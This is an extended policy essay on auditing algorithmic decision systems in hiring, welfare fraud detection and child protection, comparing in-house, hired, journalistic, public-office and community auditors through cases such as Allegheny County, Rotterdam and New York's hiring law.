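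A public register would solve several other problems. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the regulator before using a tool, in a standard machine-readable format, and that the regulator keep all old versions. The regulator could then automatically identify employers whose audits had expired. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Yearly audits may also be too infrequent for tools built on language models, so a change of model should trigger a new audit, as Facchini proposed.

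To reflect the decisions employers make, audits should report results by employer and position, at the cut-off actually used, and use test data only when it resembles data from real applicants. Vendors hold much of the necessary data, but Local Law 144 makes only employers responsible for ensuring that an audit is done. Requiring vendors to cooperate would help, since auditors have reported serious difficulty getting data.

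It is harder to say whether a law should set a pass mark. Without one, an employer can publish a bad result and do nothing. But a pass mark gives employers and vendors a reason to choose the data or comparison group that helps them meet it, and a tool can fail by chance when a group is small. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 50% for every group and 30 people from one group apply. About 10% of the time, that group's observed rate will be below 40%, which is four-fifths of the true rate. An audit with many small groups would therefore often contain a false alarm.

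A duty to respond, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would avoid some of these problems. An employer with a low ratio would have to investigate, publish an explanation and either change the tool or justify keeping it. Whether the tool was unlawful would still be judged under discrimination law. The duty would need a regulator that reads the responses and has the technical staff to challenge them. DCWP did not have such staff in the law's first two years. No place has yet tried all these features together in hiring, so New York's experience is clearer evidence of what went wrong than of how much a better law would reduce discrimination.

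## Who should audit systems used on vulnerable people?

People are vulnerable to an automated system when they depend on its decision, cannot opt out and have little means of contesting the result. Someone who needs welfare benefits, for example, has only one welfare office, while a jobseeker who distrusts one employer's software can usually apply somewhere else.

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes how a caseworker can arrive without a warrant, search every room, and ask to inspect and photograph the children undressed. Families cannot choose another agency. Many do not know the algorithm exists, and those who do cannot find out what it predicted about them.

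Some people are also afraid to complain. When Amnesty International investigated fraud algorithms at Denmark's welfare agency, it struggled to find benefit recipients who would talk because many feared reprisals from the authorities, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How We Did It*. An agency that receives few complaints cannot assume it is doing little harm.

### What an auditor needs

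A company has a reason to fix a bad product when its customers can leave. Claimants cannot leave a welfare office, so the pressure to fix a bad system has to come from an independent auditor who does not rely on the office for money or a job. The auditor also needs access to records about many people, including what happened to them after the decision, because claimants see only their own cases and cannot detect a disparity.

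Interpreting those records takes knowledge of the field as well as technical skill. A statistician may not realise, for example, that a child's removal from home can depend on whether the agency has somewhere to place the child. Claimants can seldom force a change themselves, so the auditor, or someone who acts on the audit, needs the power to compel a remedy. The auditor should also answer to the people affected, by asking them what to examine and telling them what the audit found. Otherwise, even a competent audit may address only what matters to the agency.

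Most auditors lack some of the access or authority they need. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors which of their needs went unmet, and 43 answered. Of these, 65% had no commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time, 53% could not require changes before launch, and 40% could not get the system's outputs or decisions. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the organisation never made.

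The auditors were also weak on accountability. Although 41% said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, only two auditors provided documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the missing evidence. Most respondents to the wider survey were in the United States, so it provides little evidence about auditors elsewhere.

### In-house teams

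An organisation's own staff have the best access. No first-party auditor in the survey lacked necessary data or technical access, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did, although each group had at most 16 people.

Access to a model achieves little if nobody uses it to check for bias, as happened in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that the model's code included a script to test whether the highest-scoring tenth contained too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the test. France's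 family benefits agency had not tested its model either.

A company's own staff may have reasons not to look for problems in its systems. Several people interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* described lawyers who discouraged internal audits because a company that knows about discrimination finds it harder to deny responsibility. One internal auditor said companies expected an audit to find a problem that they would then have to fix.

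In-house testing can still work. Amsterdam's staff measured Smart Check's errors during a live pilot, and the city stopped the project when the results were bad. Rotterdam also told the journalists that it had suspended its model after internal assessments found bias it could not eliminate. This fits its admission about the unused script if staff ran other tests later. But according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors backed by the government found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results.

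### Hired auditors

A hired auditor can bring skills the organisation lacks, but the client sets the scope, pays the fee and often controls publication. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned and of requiring readers to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report. Many researchers also objected, in an open letter, when pymetrics used the term "third-party audit" to market an audit it had paid for.

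A client can also suppress an audit completely. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 for a Latin American government ministry. The audited system scored 3.9 million children every month using 280 variables and sent local offices lists of those it ranked as most at risk. The ministry received the report in March 2020, but nobody published it. The paper withholds the country's name because of a confidentiality agreement.

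The auditors found that the system predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, rather than the harm it was supposed to prevent. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children who suffer serious harm do not enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

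The system's reported accuracy was also misleading. Its AUC, which reflects how well it ranked children across all thresholds, was 0.94, but at the threshold for an alert it detected only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, so the system would detect 219 of the 300 separations among 100,000 children. If it flagged the top 5%, or 5,000 children, only about 4% of them would be among those separated. A caseworker who heard "94% accurate" would have misunderstood both the share of separations the system detected and the share of flagged children who were later separated.

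The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included nobody of that age. It gave Indigenous children higher scores than others, though the developers had deliberately left out Indigenous status. Eticas recommended changes, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone made them.

Eticas had a better outcome in Brazil, where it audited Robot Laura, a tool that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the tool's alarms about men were correct, compared with 39% of those about women. It also missed a larger share of the young women who died in hospital than of the young men. The data came from 2,874 records at one hospital, so the youngest groups were probably small. But the Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned the audit, published it in full, so other hospitals could check their own tools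 for the same fault.

### Journalists, researchers and campaigners

Outside auditors can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they need records. Braun and colleagues sent requests to governments across Europe and spent nearly two years obtaining what they needed. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam provided both its code and its trained model.

Even Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of each variable instead, but the journalists found that the file also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened". *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

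With the records, the journalists could apply a version of the What-If Tool's edit to everyone at once. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. They did the same for the model's other variables, 315 in all. Being a woman, being young, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch all raised a person's score. In the city's own evaluation, the model had been only 50% better than random selection. If random checks found fraud in 10% of cases, for example, checks on the people the model selected would find it in 15%.

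The journalists could not calculate error rates by group, because Rotterdam did not give them the results of investigations into the people the model had flagged. They could show that the model gave women higher risk scores, but not whether investigators found more fraud among women. The training data also differed from the population of all welfare recipients in the city, so the size of the disparities in that population is uncertain.

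Other agencies give outsiders less access. Denmark's welfare agency gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused a joint audit. It said the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. It also said it had no demographic data and overwrote its records of high-risk cases, leaving no history to examine. In Spain, the interior ministry declined requests to audit VioGén, which estimates domestic abuse victims' risk of further violence. Eticas instead worked with victims to produce an external audit, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

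Courts can sometimes force disclosure. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that in 2022 a court ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that police could legally use only to find fugitives. The examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. But someone must have the money and courage to sue, and lawsuits usually start after people have been harmed.

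Outsiders can avoid the access problem when a system is on public sale. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru could query commercial face-analysis services like any other customer. The follow-up found smaller accuracy gaps at the three companies named in the first audit, but the companies it added still made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming companies put useful pressure on them, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured the added companies at the start and they may have begun further behind.

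Publicity may work less well on a welfare office than on a company, because claimants cannot send test queries to a fraud model and a city does not lose customers when a newspaper criticises it.

### Public audit offices and regulators

A public audit office can demand government records that a journalist has to request. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine systems after a risk analysis. The year before, it had developed a framework of basic requirements because the government had none.

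The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs and could not verify that it did so correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six organisations did not know which staff had access to their algorithm and its data.

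An auditor from outside government would have struggled to learn most of this. But although the Court of Audit found that the police do not check for bias, it did not measure the bias, and it could not make the police act. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. The Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and asked the responsible minister to intervene.

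Audit offices also examine too few systems. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the same office counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed about half of them for dangers, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. At nine systems per audit, an audit office would need decades to examine them all.

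Regulators can have stronger powers, including fines, but may not use them, as the state Comptroller's review of New York City's hiring law showed.

### The people affected

People assessed by an agency's system can describe harms that no dataset records, such as the stress of proving repeatedly that they deserve help. They can also object to the system's purpose. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about Smart Check, and the council "sharply criticized" the project, according to Lighthouse Reports. An auditor hired to equalise error rates would have had little reason to ask whether the city should score applicants at all.

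But the city went ahead with the pilot and stopped only after the results were bad. It had consulted welfare recipients but given them no power over the decision. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an internal auditor at a social media company describes many hopeful design workshops, none of which had led to changes in a model, its code or its data.

Affected people rarely have the access or technical skills to test a model, and they do not all want the same thing. A parent may want fewer child welfare investigations, while a neglected child may need an investigation and not get one. A council of current welfare recipients may not represent rejected applicants. These problems are reasons to consult several groups and pay them for their time, but they do not justify leaving the decision to people who will never face an investigation.

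### Two views of the Allegheny tool

Evaluators with different employers and aims have examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and their results seem to conflict. Allegheny County introduced the tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool searches government records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more, the tool usually labels the whole household "high risk", and staff investigate unless a supervisor overrides the default. State law requires staff to investigate reports of abuse whatever the score.

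Allegheny County hired outsiders to evaluate its Family Screening Tool (Allegheny County, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. Investigations became more likely to lead to further action or another report within 60 days, which the researchers treated as a sign that staff had chosen the right cases. The improvement partly faded, and did so faster for Black children.

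In a second study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince examined a later version of the tool and found that racial differences in decisions about reports generally narrowed but did not disappear. They warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the tool itself helped. Before its introduction, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. For removals, the researchers could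 use abuse reports as a comparison group, since staff had to investigate those with or without the tool. Two of the three researchers had helped build the tool, so they had an interest in its success.

For *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights, obtained the model's weights, along with records of reports made from 2010 to 2014, before the model existed. They calculated that it would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member "high risk", compared with 20% of other households.

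They traced part of this to the tool giving a whole household one label. If a report concerns the youngest child, a five-year-old with a score of 5, and the siblings have scores of 10 and 18, the tool labels the family high risk because of the oldest child. The ACLU also criticised the tool for using facts that families can never change, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail.

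| | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince; Rittenhouse and colleagues | ACLU |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did decisions change after the county introduced the tool? | What do the tool's design choices do to families? |
| Comparison | Staff working without the tool | Other ways to build the tool or present its scores |
| Main data | Real decisions before and after | Reports from before the tool existed |
| Staff judgement | Included | Left out of the main calculations |
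| Racial gaps | Generally narrower in the two later studies | Wide in the tool's labels |

These results can all be true because a tool that labels Black households high risk more often can still narrow a racial gap if staff treated families even more unequally without it, or if staff correct some of its recommendations. The county's evaluations give better evidence on whether the tool made racial disparities worse, and they suggest it did not. The ACLU's audit is more useful for judging whether the county needed to build the tool this way.

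When the ACLU retrained the model without the permanent markers, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have dropped the markers with almost no loss of accuracy. However, most of the disparity would have remained. For reports involving five or more people, the gap in recommended investigations between Black and other households fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points.

The outcome the tool predicts also creates a problem for the evaluations. The county's website says the score estimates the likelihood of harm, but the model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home. Rittenhouse and colleagues also used removals to count correct and mistaken decisions, so their method counts a decision to investigate as correct even if the agency removes the child unnecessarily. The ACLU declined to judge the tool's real accuracy because the tool influences the removals that are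 then used to test it.

Both kinds of evaluator depended on the county. The ACLU asked it twice for comments before publishing and received none. Another group of researchers published a study of how staff used the tool, then learned from the county that its own analysts used a different dataset and prepared it differently. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) explains that they had to repeat their work. An agency can prevent such mistakes by answering auditors' questions early.

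A randomised trial avoids some of the uncertainty of before-and-after comparisons. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes one in Northampton County that covered 4,752 reports over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. These results support the more favourable view of such tools, but a trial that measures outcomes cannot settle the ACLU's question of whether families should be able to see and challenge their scores.

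### Who pays for an audit?

Much of the world has few or no published audits of deployed systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of such systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Under a strict definition of an audit, they counted between ten and fifteen, and they found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms.

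The researchers blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill. Development banks, aid agencies and foundations pay for many of these systems, but the researchers know of no major funder that requires an independent evaluation. Their own record supports part of the argument, since each of the Eticas projects they describe took place because a funder chose to pay for it. These projects included thirteen short assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, which identified practical improvements for every system.

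Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit if funders followed this advice. Its count may also have missed some work. But *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the advice some support. Auditors in that study ranked cost as one of their two biggest barriers, along with organisations' reluctance to be audited.

Funding alone is not enough, as the suppressed child-welfare audit shows. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want funders to include a right to publish in the contract before anyone knows the results. They also want local people to do the audits, so that a foreign funder's requirement does not simply send more business to European and American firms.

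### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that every important audit also answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and why did they choose these proxies?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the agency leave its supplier?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors, delays and appeals?
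- Who can contest a decision, reach a responsible person and get a remedy in time?

They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator. They also want affected people to influence a system's objectives before launch.

In Allegheny, the test's question about proxies would have required the county to explain why removal from home was an acceptable stand-in for harm. Its question about contesting decisions would have revealed that families could not see their scores. The question about proxies would also have required a developer to defend using cost to represent illness in the US health programme.

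But filling in a form does not make the agency independent. If it answers the questions itself, it can describe its goal as legitimate and its complaints office as adequate. The proposal also sets no standard for what counts as a bad answer. It is a good way to decide what an audit should cover, if someone outside the agency checks the answers and someone has the authority to act on them.

### Objections and replies

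Privacy is the most serious objection, because welfare and child protection records contain details that could ruin someone's life if they leaked. Rotterdam's accidental disclosure shows the risk is real. Amsterdam found a safer method. Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the journalists received only totals for each group. In the audit of Dutch student grants, the national statistics office played a similar role.

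When an agency supplies the totals for its own audit, outsiders have to trust that it didn't invent them. Amsterdam also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A public audit office or statistics office could run the tests instead, which would protect privacy without requiring outsiders to trust the agency being audited.

Agencies and suppliers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. NNIT, a company that builds fraud models for Denmark's welfare system, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contracts. These concerns can justify keeping some details from the public, but not from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Some details would also do little to help people cheat, since claimants cannot change their age to lower their score. Public bodies should insist on access for auditors before they sign a contract,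 when they have the most bargaining power.

Cost matters more for small agencies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their projects needed only small teams and modest budgets, but many of the thirteen assessments were brief reviews of systems still in development. A full audit with interviews and years of outcome data would cost more. An agency could reasonably spend less on auditing software that sorts letters than on auditing a system that can lead to a child's removal, but it can't run the latter safely if it can't afford to check it.

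There are also too few experts to audit everything at once. In 2024 the UK government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, but only 84 specialised in it, and many poorer countries have almost none. A public body can build some capacity quickly, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did when it developed a framework and completed nine audits within about two years. Auditors can also reuse published methods and work with caseworkers who know how decisions are made in practice. Until there are more experts, governments will have to choose which systems to audit first, and a good basis for choosing is how much people depend on the decision.

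The Court of Audit warns that stopping an algorithm can also do harm. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor should therefore examine what will replace a system before recommending that an agency turn it off.

### Dividing the work

Since no single auditor has independence, access, expertise, power and a duty to the people affected, it makes sense to divide the work.

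| Task | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the questions | Affected people and caseworkers, with the auditor | They know which harms matter and can challenge the purpose |
| Run the tests | Independent specialists, with a public audit office to secure the records | Specialists have the skills and the office has the legal power |
| Pay | The system's funder, or a public budget outside the agency's control | The auditor does not need to please the agency |
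| Publish | The auditor, under a right fixed in advance | The agency cannot suppress bad results |
| Stop the system | An elected council, a regulator or a court | They can give binding orders |

Amsterdam came close to this. Welfare recipients commented on the design, city staff and journalists tested the model, the journalists published the results, and an elected council oversaw the official who ended the pilot. The main weakness was that people who objected to the project's purpose could not delay it.

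Giving affected people a veto would be hard to justify in every case. Taxpayers also have an interest in preventing fraud, and parents should not be able to block a tool that might protect their children. A more modest rule would let affected people put their objections to the elected council before the agency spends money on development, and require the council to answer them publicly. They might still lose, but a council finds it easier to reject a proposal than to abandon a system it has already paid for.

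Dividing the work can also make it easier to avoid blame. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that when the supplier, the model's developers and the affected children are in different countries, everyone can say someone else is responsible. The same could happen within one city if the auditor only reports, the agency waits for the regulator, and the regulator waits for a complaint. To prevent this, the law or the contract should name one official who must decide, by a fixed date after the audit, whether the system continues, changes or stops.
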